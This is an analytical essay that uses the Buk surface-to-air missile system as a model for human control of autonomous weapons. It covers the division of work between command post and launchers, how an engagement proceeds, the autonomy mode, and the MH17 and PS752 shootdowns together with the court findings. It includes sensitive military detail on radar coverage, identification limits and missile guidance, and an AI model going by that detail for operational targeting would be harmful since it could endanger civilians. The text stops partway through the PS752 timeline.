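# Command posts and missile launchers as a model for human control of autonomous weapons

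## What do the command post and the launchers each do?

The Buk is a family of medium-range surface-to-air missile systems. The Soviet Union began developing it in 1972 and brought the complete system into service in 1980. Russia, Ukraine and several other countries have operated it since. NATO calls the early versions SA-11 Gadfly. The vehicles run on tracks, so a Buk unit can travel with an army and protect it from aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles. One vehicle searches the sky, another serves as the command post, and several more carry the missiles. Data links connect the vehicles.

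In normal use, the people in the command post choose the targets and authorise the launches. But each main launcher also has its own radar, so its crew can find and attack an aircraft without the command post, which Buk specialists call autonomous operation. A single launcher of this kind fired the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The Buk is a working example, several decades old, of a few people supervising several armed machines that can operate without them. How much control the supervisors have depends first on how tasks are divided between the vehicles.

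### The vehicles of a battery

A Buk battery has four kinds of combat vehicle. The index numbers below are for the original version; later versions add a suffix, as in 9A310M1.

| Vehicle | Index | Crew | Work in the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command post (CP) | 9S470 | 6 | Combines radar data, selects targets, assigns them to launchers |
| Search radar | 9S18 | 3 | Detects and identifies aircraft at long range |
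| Transporter erector launcher and radar (TELAR) | 9A310 | 4 | Tracks a target, fires up to four missiles, guides them |
| Launcher-loader, a transporter erector launcher (TEL) | 9A39 | 3 | Carries eight missiles, reloads TELARs, can fire four with a TELAR's help |

Missilery.info's *Anti-aircraft missile system 9K37 Beech*, a translated Russian account of the first version, lists the crew sizes and puts six TELARs and three launcher-loaders under one command post. That makes 42 people, including six in the command post, and 48 missiles, 36 of them ready to fire.

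The index numbers 9A310 and 9A39 are easy to confuse. The 9A310 is the TELAR, and the 9A39 is the reloading vehicle. Kopp (2009), in *NIIP 9K37/9K37M1/9K317 Buk M1/M2 Self Propelled Air Defence System*, swaps them in a paragraph on the system's history but has them right in the list of components. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2015), which examined the wreckage of MH17, and the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) both use 9A310 for the TELAR. The distinction matters here because the 9A39 has no radar, so it can launch a missile but needs a TELAR to track the target and guide the missile to it.

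The command post's crew has the widest view, with target reports from the search radar, all six TELARs and higher headquarters. According to Missilery.info, the equipment can process reports on 46 targets within a radius of 100 km and hand over up to six of them to the launchers. A handover gives the target's direction to within one degree and its distance to within 400 to 700 metres, and the TELAR's own radar then has to find the aircraft. The crew also assigns each TELAR a sector to cover. The command post's displays show how many missiles each launcher has left, which launchers are transmitting, and what they are working on.

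IHS Jane's 360's *Missile profile* (2014) gives the same proportions: one command post, one search radar, six launchers, and one launcher-loader for every two launchers. For the later Buk-M1-2, Kopp lists four to six TELARs and an equal number of launcher-loaders. Other Soviet designs have similar ratios. According to Kopp's *Warsaw Pact / Russian Air Defence Command Posts* (2008), the Ranzhir, a command post for shorter-range weapons, usually supports four to six vehicles.

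IHS Jane's 360 calls the whole group under one command post a battery, as do most Western writers. In Soviet organisation the group was a battalion, and a battery was a third of it, with two TELARs and a launcher-loader. Four battalions made up a brigade, which had its own command post, the Polyana-D4. A later model of the Polyana distributes targets among missile units and helps protect friendly aircraft from them, according to a description by Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, that Kopp reproduces. So the six people in a Buk command post also have supervisors, and they get some of their information about the sky from the brigade's command post.

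### Why each launcher has a radar

The Buk replaced the Kub (NATO's SA-6), which the Soviet Union supplied to Egypt after 1967 and which proved lethal in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. A Kub battery had four launch vehicles and a single radar vehicle. Its missiles used semi-active radar homing, in which the missile carries a receiver but no transmitter. A radar on the ground therefore has to illuminate the target, holding a beam on it while the missile steers towards the reflection. Because a battery had only one radar to do this, it could not start a second engagement until the first missile had reached its target, however many loaded launchers stood by, according to an article on the website Weapons and Warfare based on an analysis by the magazine Aviation Week.

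A rough calculation shows how much having only one illuminator limits a battery. Suppose six aircraft approach together at 250 metres per second, and the battery fires its first missile when they are 25 km away. The missile flies at the Buk's published speed of 850 metres per second, and the crew needs 18 seconds, the upper end of the Buk's reaction time, between one engagement and the next. Missile and target close at 1,100 metres per second and meet after about 23 seconds. By the time the crew can fire again, the remaining aircraft are less than 15 km away. The crew fires the third missile when they are about 7 km away. Before it could fire a fourth, the survivors would be less than a kilometre away, inside the Buk's minimum range of about 3.5 km. The battery therefore stops only three of the six aircraft, even if it never misses. With six illuminators, it could attack all of them at once.

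Israel exploited this weakness in Lebanon in 1982. Its air force sent a wave of decoys towards the Kubs and other air defences. Once the Kub crews had locked on to the decoys, they could not respond to the fighters that followed, which destroyed the Kubs.

Lebanon showed the fault at its worst, but the Soviet leadership had ordered the Buk ten years earlier, and the system had been in service for two years when the decoys flew. Its designers had foreseen the problem and put a tracking and illuminating radar on every launcher, which, as Kopp notes, removed the bottleneck. From 1978 the Soviet army also attached one of the new launchers to each older Kub battery, which doubled the number of targets the battery could engage, according to IHS Jane's 360. A full Buk battery, with six TELARs, can engage six targets.

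The main purpose of each launcher's radar, then, was to let one command post direct several attacks at once. Letting launchers fight independently was a further choice. Weapons and Warfare reports that the Soviet military and the designers added backup modes so that a TELAR could go on fighting if NATO's anti-radar missiles silenced or destroyed the search radar. A radar on every launcher made that possible, but the designers could instead have built a launcher that illuminated targets only on instruction from the command post.

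### An engagement from detection to impact

In central mode, when the battery works as a whole, several vehicles handle an engagement in turn. NLR and Missilery.info describe the order of events by vehicle but don't assign the steps to particular crew members.

Detection usually starts at brigade headquarters, which sends the command post information about approaching aircraft. The command post's crew uses the search radar to look for them. This radar, the 9S18, has a crew of three and a range of roughly 120 km, or 45 km against an aircraft flying at 30 metres. Its antenna takes between 4.5 and 18 seconds to make a full turn. The radar's data link carries up to 75 marks per sweep to the command post, where successive marks form a track of the aircraft's position, speed and direction.

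Identification happens before any launcher is given the target, and it relies partly on IFF (identification friend or foe). An interrogator on the ground sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a cooperating aircraft returns the correct reply. For example, a battery's crew may query a jet returning from a raid and let it pass when the right code comes back. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply, and neither will an airliner that carries no military transponder.

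According to Weapons and Warfare, the interrogator sits above the search radar's antenna, and there is no sign of one on the TELAR. The site seems to have inferred its absence from the vehicle's visible equipment, so that claim needs confirmation from a technical manual. The improved 9S18M version of the radar can also analyse the flutter that turning engine blades leave in an echo, which should be enough to tell a Boeing 777 from a small attack jet.

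Rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom a crew may use force, determine what it may do when an identification is uncertain. NATO air-defence crews under "weapons tight" may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile, while crews under "weapons free" may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft ignores an IFF query and nothing else is known about it, a crew may fire at it under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

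The next step is the engagement decision, the choice to attack a particular aircraft. In central mode, the command post makes it. According to Missilery.info, its crew can select the dangerous targets and distribute them among the TELARs by hand, or leave either task to the computer. Automation probably saves little time, since Kopp reports that setting a task on the Ranzhir takes one second automatically and at most five by hand. Automatic distribution only determines which launcher takes which target, whereas with automatic selection, a crew that accepts the computer's list is approving a choice it did not make.

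The assignment then goes to a TELAR. Its crew of four searches the indicated part of the sky with the vehicle's own radar, locks on to the aircraft, and waits for it to come within range. The crew can then fire a missile from the TELAR or from a launcher-loader working with it. Kopp gives a reaction time of 15 to 18 seconds for the early versions, and Missilery.info gives 22. The Hague District Court's *Summary of the day in court* (2022), on the MH17 judgment, describes firing a Buk missile as a deliberate act that follows a technical procedure.

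Those reaction times assume that the launcher is already fully switched on. According to a Ukrainian training manual cited by the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service, a TELAR needs at least two and a half minutes to move from its second state of readiness to its first. Missilery.info gives only 20 seconds for the move from standby to operation, so the two figures presumably have different starting points. The prosecutors add that enemy radar systems can detect a TELAR in the first state. A crew therefore has a reason to stay in the second state until someone else has found a target, which in a full battery is the job of the search radar and the command post.

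After launch, the TELAR has to keep illuminating the target. The missile steers by proportional navigation, a method that works from the direction in which the seeker sees the target. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and no correction is necessary. If it starts to turn, the missile accelerates sideways in proportion:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V the closing speed, ω the rate at which the line of sight turns, and N a constant that designers usually set between 3 and 5. According to NLR, a missile fired at an aircraft flying straight and level, such as an airliner, makes one correction soon after launch and then flies a more or less straight path.

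This form of guidance leaves the crew some control after firing. A missile travelling at 850 metres per second takes about half a minute to cover 25 km, and it depends on the TELAR's beam throughout. A crew that recognises a mistake early in the flight can switch off the beam, which takes away the missile's guidance. In the last moments, the missile may be too close to the target for this to make a difference.

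The missile can damage an aircraft without hitting it. A proximity fuse sends out a forward-angled cone of radar energy and sets off the 70 kg warhead shortly after part of the target crosses the cone. The version of the warhead that NLR identified in the MH17 case throws out about 7,800 ready-made metal fragments.

Assessment is the last step. The command post's displays show how each TELAR's engagement is going, and if the target is still flying, the battery fires a second missile. In Soviet tests and simulations, one missile had a 0.7 to 0.8 chance of hitting an aircraft flying steadily and a 0.6 chance of hitting one manoeuvring hard. If the two shots are independent, a second missile raises the chance of at least one hit to between 0.91 and 0.96 for the steady aircraft and to 0.84 for the manoeuvring one.

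### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automated weapons describe human control by the operator's place in this loop of detecting, deciding and firing.

A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the attack. A Buk crew that must order each launch is in the loop.

A person is on the loop if they watch, and can stop, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. For example, the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on some warships, has an automatic setting in which it shoots at incoming missiles unless the crew intervenes.

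When people are out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody can intervene. An example would be an unattended launcher that fired at every aircraft entering its sector.

In central mode, a Buk battery has people in the loop at two points. The command post's crew assigns the target and authorises the launch, and the TELAR's crew locks on and fires. Without the command post, the four people in the TELAR still have to fire the missile themselves, so by the usual definition a human remains in the loop. The standard terms cover whether somebody approves an attack, but not how many people have examined the target or how much of the sky they could see.

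## What changes when a TELAR works alone?

In autonomy mode, a TELAR's crew of four searches for, identifies and chooses targets, which other vehicles do in a full battery. The crew locks on and fires in both modes. The Joint Investigation Team, which investigated how flight MH17 came down, reports in its *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023) that the four are usually a commander, two operators and a driver. The commander talks to battalion or brigade headquarters and is the only person aboard who may launch a missile.

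| Step | Central mode | Autonomy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The search radar covers the full circle, and brigade headquarters sends warnings | The TELAR's own radar sweeps a 120-degree sector |
| Identification | The command post and search radar identify the aircraft before handing it over | The TELAR's crew relies on its own instruments |
| Choice of target | The command post's crew chooses, by hand or with its computer | The TELAR's crew chooses from the aircraft on its display |
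| Permission to fire | The command post gives it | The TELAR's commander decides, unless the crew can reach headquarters by radio |
| Lock-on and launch | The TELAR's crew | The TELAR's crew |
| Guidance | The TELAR's radar illuminates the target | The same |
| Assessment | The command post's crew follows every engagement | The TELAR's crew follows its own |

Aviation Week's *Buk Missile System Lethal, But Undiscriminating* (2014), which Weapons and Warfare drew on, describes the controls, citing an experienced analyst of Russian radar. The radar's automatic modes find the aircraft within range and show them on a display. An operator then picks one and orders the system to lock on to it, illuminate it and shoot. The system keeps the beam on the target and guides the missile.

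The engagement decision therefore moves to the TELAR's crew. In central mode, 13 people in three vehicles take part in an attack, with three in the search radar, six in the command post and four in the TELAR. In autonomy mode only the TELAR's four remain, and one of them is the driver. They are also less prepared to make the decision. Aviation Week reports that the designers meant the mode as a last resort for the TELAR's operators, who have less training than the command vehicle's crew. Operating the controls is apparently easier than making the decision. In a July 2014 interview cited by the Kyiv Post, the aviation expert Michael Pietrucha called the interface relatively simple for a well-trained crew.

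### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Air-defence officers call a unit autonomous when it works without its higher headquarters. In US doctrine, this means the unit has lost all contact with the levels above it, so its commander takes full responsibility for choosing and attacking targets. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the word describes a machine. US Defense Department policy applies it to a weapon system that can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has switched it on.

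A TELAR cut off from its battery is autonomous in the officers' sense, but it is not an autonomous weapon because its crew selects the target and fires.

Technical writers use "autonomous" in ways that make its two senses easy to confuse. Aviation Week wrote that the backup modes "permit the Telars to detect and attack targets autonomously". A reader who knows the word from the weapons debate will conclude that the vehicle decides, but in the article's next paragraph an operator gives the orders. Kopp calls the launcher of the later Buk-M2 "fully autonomous" on a page that also shows its crew's stations in photographs. In his survey of Soviet and Russian radars, he uses "autonomously" for a radar that searches without direction from another radar, which doesn't imply anything about who orders the launch.

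A TELAR can attack autonomously, but it doesn't follow that it can attack without an operator. Officers call a TELAR autonomous when it works without a command post, whereas in the weapons debate an autonomous weapon is one that attacks without an operator. The claim that autonomy mode removes the operator depends on mixing up these two senses.

The MH17 investigators treated the launch as a human decision. In 2016 the Joint Investigation Team asked whether the crew had decided for themselves or had carried out a superior's command. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study that brings air-defence cases into the autonomous weapons debate, likewise discusses MH17 in a chapter on the human operator's role in targeting decisions.

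### Why the designers added the mode

Anti-radar missiles home in on a radar's transmissions. A Buk battery has only one search radar, which has to transmit to work. The backup modes were a precaution against losing that radar, at a time when, according to Aviation Week, NATO's anti-radar missiles were improving rapidly.

The battery could not count on shooting such missiles down. Kopp reproduces a Rosoboronexport table comparing versions of the Buk. It lists no capability against HARM, an American anti-radar missile, for the Buk-M1, which entered service in 1983. Only the Buk-M1-2, from the 1990s, has a stated range against HARM, of up to 20 km.

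Letting TELARs work alone could make a battery much harder to disable. Suppose that each radar in the battery has an even chance of surviving a raid, independently of the others. If the TELARs could fire only at targets that the search radar had found, the raid would have an even chance of disabling the whole battery by destroying that one radar. If each TELAR can search for itself, the raid has to destroy all six, and the chance of that is one in 64. In a real raid, the losses may not be independent, since one attack may hit several vehicles, but the advantage is still large under most assumptions.

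Working alone also exposes a TELAR, because searching with its own radar gives away its position. The Joint Investigation Team's full report in Dutch, *Resultaten van het JIT MH17 onderzoek naar de bemanningsleden van de Buk-TELAR* (2023), explains that crews in hostile territory therefore use their own radar as little as they can. The threat that justified letting the TELAR work alone also gives its crew a reason to look at a target only briefly before firing.

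### What the crew can no longer see

A TELAR working alone has its own radar but lacks the separate search radar, which has a much wider view. Shortly after the loss of MH17, the Associated Press' *Without Radar, Missile May Not Have Identified Jet* (2014) suggested that the people who fired may not have had the right systems to identify the aircraft. The headline is slightly wrong, because a Buk missile cannot find an aircraft without radar.

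According to Kopp's *Engagement and Fire Control Radars* (2009), when a TELAR searches alone, its radar takes four seconds to sweep a sector 120 degrees wide and six to seven degrees high. The crew can turn the launcher to face another way, but they then lose sight of the first sector, so two thirds of the horizon is always out of view.

Each sweep is also only seven degrees high. An airliner 10 km up and 34 km away is about 16 degrees above the horizon, so a sweep that starts at the horizon passes well below it. The crew needs three sweeps, or 12 seconds, to search from the horizon up to 21 degrees.

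A command post makes the TELAR's search much easier by telling it where to look. The radar then searches a patch only 10 degrees wide and 7 degrees high, which takes two seconds. It spends five to six times as long on each part of that patch as it would when sweeping the whole sector.

The crew of a lone TELAR will also normally have much less warning than a full battery. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes almost six minutes to get from the edge of the search radar's 120 km range to a point 34 km from the battery, about as far away as MH17 was when the missile left the launcher. In central mode, the command post's crew can use those minutes to watch the aircraft's course and ask headquarters about it. The Kyiv Post says a TELAR starts tracking its target at about 32 km, the range it gives for the missiles, but that is too low because MH17 was farther away at launch.

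The TELAR's radar gives a poor estimate of a target's speed if it observes the target only briefly. Kopp cites a range error of 175 metres for this radar. If two readings taken four seconds apart are wrong by that much in opposite directions, the calculated speed is off by almost 90 metres per second, about a third of an airliner's speed. With 40 seconds between readings, the same errors change the result by less than nine metres per second. A crew that wants a reliable speed therefore has to transmit for longer and accept the risk of detection.

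A TELAR working alone doesn't have the search radar's IFF interrogator, which, according to Aviation Week, has most likely been upgraded to current civilian standards. If so, the battery can use it to query airliners as well as military aircraft. The TELAR would also have to get flight plans and other civil traffic data from outside, through the command post or headquarters.

The other is recognizing a target's type from its engine echoes. The magazine acknowledges that such techniques are closely guarded, so its confidence in them is an informed guess. Wikipedia's *Buk missile system* mentions a digital system in the Buk-M1 that classifies targets by their radar returns but does not say which vehicle carries it. A TELAR with such a system might be able to tell a plane from a helicopter, but to avoid shooting down an airliner, it would have to tell one large jet from another.

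According to the Joint Investigation Team's Dutch report, a TELAR working alone still has its radar, which gives a target's speed, height, direction and manoeuvrability. The radar can show a target's size only relative to other objects it has detected. The vehicle also has a camera, which is useless when cloud blocks the view. These clues may be enough to rule out a fighter that is turning hard, but they are little help in telling an airliner from a military transport, because both are large and may fly high, straight and level. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Dutch evidence that a TELAR acting alone could not tell military from civilian aircraft, according to a court statement quoted by Dhaka Stream.

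Outside data can make up for some of this. According to the Dutch report, a TELAR's crew can use data from external radars, including those outside its own battery. The crew of a lone TELAR may therefore know a lot about the surrounding airspace if someone is sending it radar data, and very little otherwise.

Finally, a TELAR crew working alone has no second crew to check its judgement. In central mode, the command post's crew chooses the target and the TELAR's crew fires at it, and the two crews have different information. The TELAR's crew may notice that an aircraft doesn't match its description, and the command post's crew may notice that a TELAR has locked on to the wrong aircraft. In autonomy mode, the two operators can question each other or their commander, but all three rely on the same radar, so a misleading radar picture misleads all of them.

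### Does a TELAR have its own IFF?

Sources disagree on whether the TELAR has an IFF interrogator. Aviation Week said it has none, arguing that the designers had no need for one because a full battery identifies aircraft first. Kopp's radar survey lists an interrogator among the parts of the TELAR's radar, together with an optical tracker and a data link.

The investigators' report describes an IFF system on the TELAR that can recognise only friendly military aircraft and marks everything else, including airliners, as "foe". The investigators had access to classified sources and had questioned members of the Russian brigade that owned the launcher, whereas Aviation Week seems to have relied on the vehicle's appearance, so Kopp is probably right that the interrogator exists. The magazine was still right about the practical danger, since this interrogator does not protect civil aircraft.

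The word "foe" becomes more misleading as more civilian aircraft come within range. If five enemy and five friendly military aircraft come within range during a day, and all the friendly transponders work, the system marks only the five enemies as foes. If 15 airliners also come within range, the system still works as intended but marks 20 aircraft as foes, and only a quarter of them are enemies.

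The designers were preparing for a war with NATO, in which few airliners would have been flying near the front, so a crew that trusted its IFF would seldom have hit one. The same crew is far more likely to hit an airliner in a limited conflict beneath open air routes. If its own side has no aircraft in the area, the IFF returns the same result for every target, so it can't help the crew tell an airliner from an enemy aircraft.

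A launcher that works alone can be better equipped than this. The Osa, an older Soviet system with a shorter range, carries a search radar, a tracking radar and missiles on one vehicle. According to Kopp, its search radar scans the full circle 33 times a minute and has an IFF antenna above the main reflector. Aviation Week's statement that the launch units of other air-defence systems cannot fire without central guidance is therefore too broad. It is true of the Kub and of the S-125, another Soviet missile system, whose launchers have no radar. The Osa's designers expected its crew to find and identify targets alone, while the Buk's designers gave that work to other vehicles but still let the launcher fight without them.

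### Can the command post block a launch?

A command post can easily stop a launcher that has no radar. According to Kopp, the Kub's launch vehicles received the target's position over a data link from the radar vehicle and used it to aim their launchers. If the radar crew sent nothing, the launcher's crew had no target to aim at.

The TELAR has everything it needs to fire, so stopping it would take either an order or a special device. Neither Kopp nor Aviation Week mentions a device that would let the command post lock a TELAR's missiles. A lock that opened only when permission arrived would conflict with the purpose of autonomy mode, because it would disarm every TELAR as soon as the command post was destroyed, which is one of the times crews would most need to fight alone. If the Buk has such a lock, the crew must be able to override it. A lock that closed on a stop signal from the command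 post would be compatible with autonomy mode, but it would fail whenever the link failed.

The published evidence therefore suggests that the hold is procedural, meaning that a rule forbids firing without permission but does not physically prevent it. The rule that only the TELAR's commander may launch and an order from the command post to wait are both procedural holds.

A procedural hold can survive the loss of the data link if the crew still has a radio. The TELAR's commander can find a target with the vehicle's own radar, describe it to headquarters and ask for permission to fire. Headquarters then keeps release authority even though the crew does the searching. This is a stronger safeguard if the officer at headquarters can check the description against a radar picture or a list of civil flights. Without either, the officer can only approve or reject the request based on the crew's report,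 which will describe a military transport if the crew has mistaken an airliner for one.

Formal authority may also differ from what happens in the field. The Joint Investigation Team made this point about the Russian brigade, whose commander was formally responsible for its missions and for knowing where its units were.

### Calling off a missile after launch

A crew may be able to save an aircraft by switching off the TELAR's beam, depending on how early they do it and how the missile behaves without a signal.

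The MH17 case gives an idea of the time available. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021) said in its closing speech at the trial that about 32 seconds passed between launch and impact. At launch, the airliner was about 34 km away and 10 km up, or about 35 km away in a straight line. The missile and airliner would have to close at about 1,100 metres per second to cover that distance in 32 seconds, which is consistent with the missile's published speed.

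Proportional navigation makes a late abort unreliable, because it puts the missile on a collision course well before impact. If guidance then stops, and both continue in straight lines at constant speed, the missile passes the aircraft at a distance of roughly

M = V × t² × ω

where V is the closing speed, t the time left before they would have met, and ω the rate at which the direction to the target was still turning, in radians per second. Suppose this rate is down to a hundredth of a degree per second. If the crew switches off the beam 20 seconds before impact, the missile passes about 77 metres away. If they do so five seconds before impact, it passes within five metres. The proximity fuse has its own transmitter and does not need the TELAR's beam, so at that distance the warhead could still destroy the aircraft. An airliner is an especially bad case because it flies straight and gives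 the missile little left to correct.

If the missile stopped compensating for gravity when the signal disappeared, it would fall about 2 km below its path in 20 seconds and about 120 metres in five. But its autopilot may go on compensating, and Kopp notes that details of the autopilot, the fuse and the data links are not public. Switching off in the first ten seconds or so would very probably save the aircraft, but switching off in the last five seconds might not.

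Other designs give the crew a more dependable way to stop a missile in flight. The S-200, a long-range Soviet system, also uses semi-active missiles, but Kopp describes a radio link that lets its crew order a missile to destroy itself. The Buk-M1-2's missile has a data link for the middle part of its flight, which could in principle carry a similar order.

An abort also requires somebody to realise that the target is wrong. After launch, a lone crew has the same radar picture that led it to fire, and only half a minute to reinterpret it. A correction is more likely to come from someone with other information, such as someone at a command post who has just matched the track to a civil flight. That person has to understand the mistake, reach the crew and persuade them to switch off early in the missile's flight.

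An active seeker removes this option. It carries its own transmitter, so once it has found the target, the missile no longer needs the beam from the ground. Kopp reports that the Russian firm Agat has offered one for all Buk missiles, with a claimed range of 70 km against a target with a radar cross-section of five square metres. If the claim is accurate, the seeker could find many targets before the missile left the launcher. According to Weapons and Warfare, the newer Buk-M3 uses an active, fire-and-forget missile. Its crew can switch off the radar after firing and drive away before an anti-radar missile arrives, but switching it off no longer stops the attack. To do that, they would need a radio link to the missile and an abort command that it could carry out.

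## What happened when launchers fired without a command post's approval?

Crews acting without a command post's approval shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 in 2020, killing 474 people in total. In both cases people chose the target and fired, apparently believing it was military. The launcher that hit MH17 had no command post with it. The launcher that hit PS752 had a command centre, and its crew had orders not to fire without the centre's permission. As far as the evidence shows, neither crew received the information about civil flights that could have corrected the mistake.

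### MH17: a launcher sent out alone

In July 2014 Russian-backed separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic were fighting the Ukrainian army. The District Court of The Hague, which tried four men over the loss of MH17, described the events in its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022). On 16 July the separatists suffered heavy losses and had too little defence against Ukrainian air strikes. That night their fighters brought a Buk TELAR across the border from Russia.

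Sergey Dubinskiy, a senior separatist commander, directed the transport, and his subordinate Leonid Kharchenko organised the escort. Photographs and videos show a single TELAR with four missiles travelling from Donetsk to Snizhne on a flatbed trailer. It then drove south on its own tracks to a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. The field was the highest ground within five kilometres, and rows of trees screened it from view. No search radar or command post went with the launcher.

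The missile struck MH17 on the afternoon of 17 July, killing all 283 passengers and 15 crew. A separatist fighter known in court as M58 was at a checkpoint near the field. He heard a loud explosion, watched a missile fly off and an aircraft fall, and then saw a TELAR with one missile missing. M58 said there was joy at hitting what they thought was a military aircraft, then horror when it became clear that it was an airliner. Early the next morning somebody filmed the launcher in Luhansk, on its way back to Russia with three missiles.

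The judges concluded that whoever fired had apparently mistaken the target for a military aircraft. They could not establish what the crew did at the moment of launch, who gave the order to fire, or why. So a commander elsewhere may have ordered the attack, even though the crew had no command post to approve it.

If someone ordered the crew to fire, the order probably came by telephone or radio. The separatists arranged much of the deployment in phone calls, which investigators later obtained. Oleg Pulatov, who coordinated the fighting in the area, called a number that the judges attributed to the TELAR's crew, and someone called back from that number, but they never got through to each other. Prosecutors argued that Pulatov connected the crew with the separatists' intelligence branch, and they pointed to a supposed link between him and people on the ground who watched for aircraft. The judges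 called that link speculative at best. It therefore remains unknown whether anyone told the crew about the approaching aircraft. Someone could have given the crew an order or a warning by phone, but could not have shown them a radar picture that way.

### Why the judges called the launch deliberate

The District Court of The Hague based this finding on how the weapon works. Before firing, a Buk crew identifies a target, checks it, and decides whether to attack. The crew can stop at any of these stages, for example if it recognises a civil aircraft. The system also needs a highly trained crew, a suitable site and a fixed sequence of technical steps. The judges reasoned that nobody fires a Buk missile by accident or on impulse, so whoever fired this one intended to bring down the aircraft they targeted.

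Pulatov's lawyers offered another explanation, that a Ukrainian TELAR aimed at an Air India aircraft to the east and hit MH17 by mistake. The judges rejected this for several reasons, including the way the Buk guides its missile. A beam aimed at the Air India aircraft would not have reached MH17, which was approaching from the northwest, so the missile would have had no reflection from MH17 to follow. The same reasoning suggests that the crew near Pervomaiskyi had their beam on MH17 and hit the aircraft they had selected, though they were wrong about what it was.

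Under Dutch law, that mistake did not cancel the intent. Soldiers in an international war may attack enemy aircraft without committing a crime, but the judges found that the separatists did not have this immunity, because Russia denied that they belonged to its forces. So shooting down a military aircraft would also have been murder. The judges did accept that the mistake made the killers somewhat less culpable.

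The trained crew could have launched deliberately, as the judges described, and still have identified its target very poorly, because a fixed procedure doesn't give a crew any information that its instruments cannot collect. The judges' description also doesn't prove that the crew made every check, since the judges had no record of what the crew did.

The convictions rest on decisions that others made before the launch. The judges gave Dubinskiy and Kharchenko life sentences for helping to bring the TELAR to the field and guard it. They gave the same sentence to Igor Girkin, the separatists' military commander, although prosecutors had not proved that he knew about this TELAR before it fired. Under Dutch law, a person can be responsible for a crime that others carry out if he accepts that such crimes will happen and has the power to decide whether they do. Girkin met both conditions. The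 judges acquitted Pulatov because he met only the first. He knew about the TELAR and did not object, but he had no authority to overrule Dubinskiy.

### The European Court's ruling on a TELAR in isolation

Three years later, on 9 July 2025, the 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber unanimously held Russia responsible for the attack. According to the Court's press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), Russia had done nothing to ensure that anyone verified the missile's target accurately, or to protect the people on board.

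In the part of the ruling quoted by the aviation news service FlightGlobal, the judges accepted the Dutch evidence that a lone TELAR could not tell military from civil aircraft. They held that deploying one "in isolation" would breach international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, unless the people deploying it took other measures to identify targets. They found that Russia had taken none and had therefore broken the principle of distinction, which allows forces to attack only military targets, and the principle of precautions, which requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

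A force could comply with the ruling without a command post by giving a lone TELAR's crew a reliable identification from another source, such as a distant radar station with access to civil flight plans. But a commander who deploys the TELAR knowing that its crew has no such source would break the law, whatever the crew does later.

The judges found that the choice of location was also a breach. Airliners were still crossing the area, and Russia knew or should have known that the TELAR put them in immediate danger. According to FlightGlobal, the judges said Russia could have notified Ukraine of the TELAR's presence or closed the surrounding airspace. Either step could have protected airliners even if the crew still could not recognise one.

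The technical finding deserves some caution because Russia took no part in this stage of the case and did not contest the Dutch evidence. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the Joint Investigation Team and the Hague court for its facts. But the finding agrees with the investigators' detailed description of the TELAR's instruments. The European Court also did not have to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired, since it held Russia responsible for both.

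Russia still denies any involvement, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said of the judgment, "we consider it void", according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, argued that the missile came from near Zaroshchenske instead. In the Hague trial, Dutch and Belgian experts could not reproduce the company's calculations, and the judges noted that material the Russian authorities had presented in their own defence had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed signs of tampering.

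### PS752: a launcher with a command centre

Flight PS752 took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport on 8 January 2020 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted that its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had shot it down by mistake.

Two official accounts explain how this happened. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021, and the Government of Canada published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) three months later. A team of Canadian officials wrote the second report using public sources and classified intelligence. They had no access to the crash site or the Iranian witnesses, so they had to take some of the timings from Iran's reports. They found no reason to doubt those timings.

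Iran was expecting an American attack that night. A US drone had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January, and Iran had just retaliated by firing about 22 ballistic missiles at two air bases in Iraq. Its air defences were on their highest level of alert. One unit west of Tehran was a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian system that carries a search radar, a tracking radar and missiles on one vehicle, usually with a crew of three or four. The crew had to contact a command centre, which Iran calls the Coordination Center, to verify each target and get permission to fire.

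| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The Tor arrives at its position |
| About 02:00 | Iran fires missiles at the bases in Iraq |
| About 04:00 | The military starts approving every departure from the airport |
| 04:54 | The crew moves the Tor 100 metres, according to Iran, and its direction reading becomes wrong |
| 05:00 to 05:39 | Four airliners take off |
| 05:55 | PS752 receives clearance to start its engines |
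| 06:07 | The crew switches the Tor from standby to operation, according to Iran |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The Tor's operator classifies the aircraft as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target, according to Iran, but the message does not reach the command centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
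| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | PS752 crashes |

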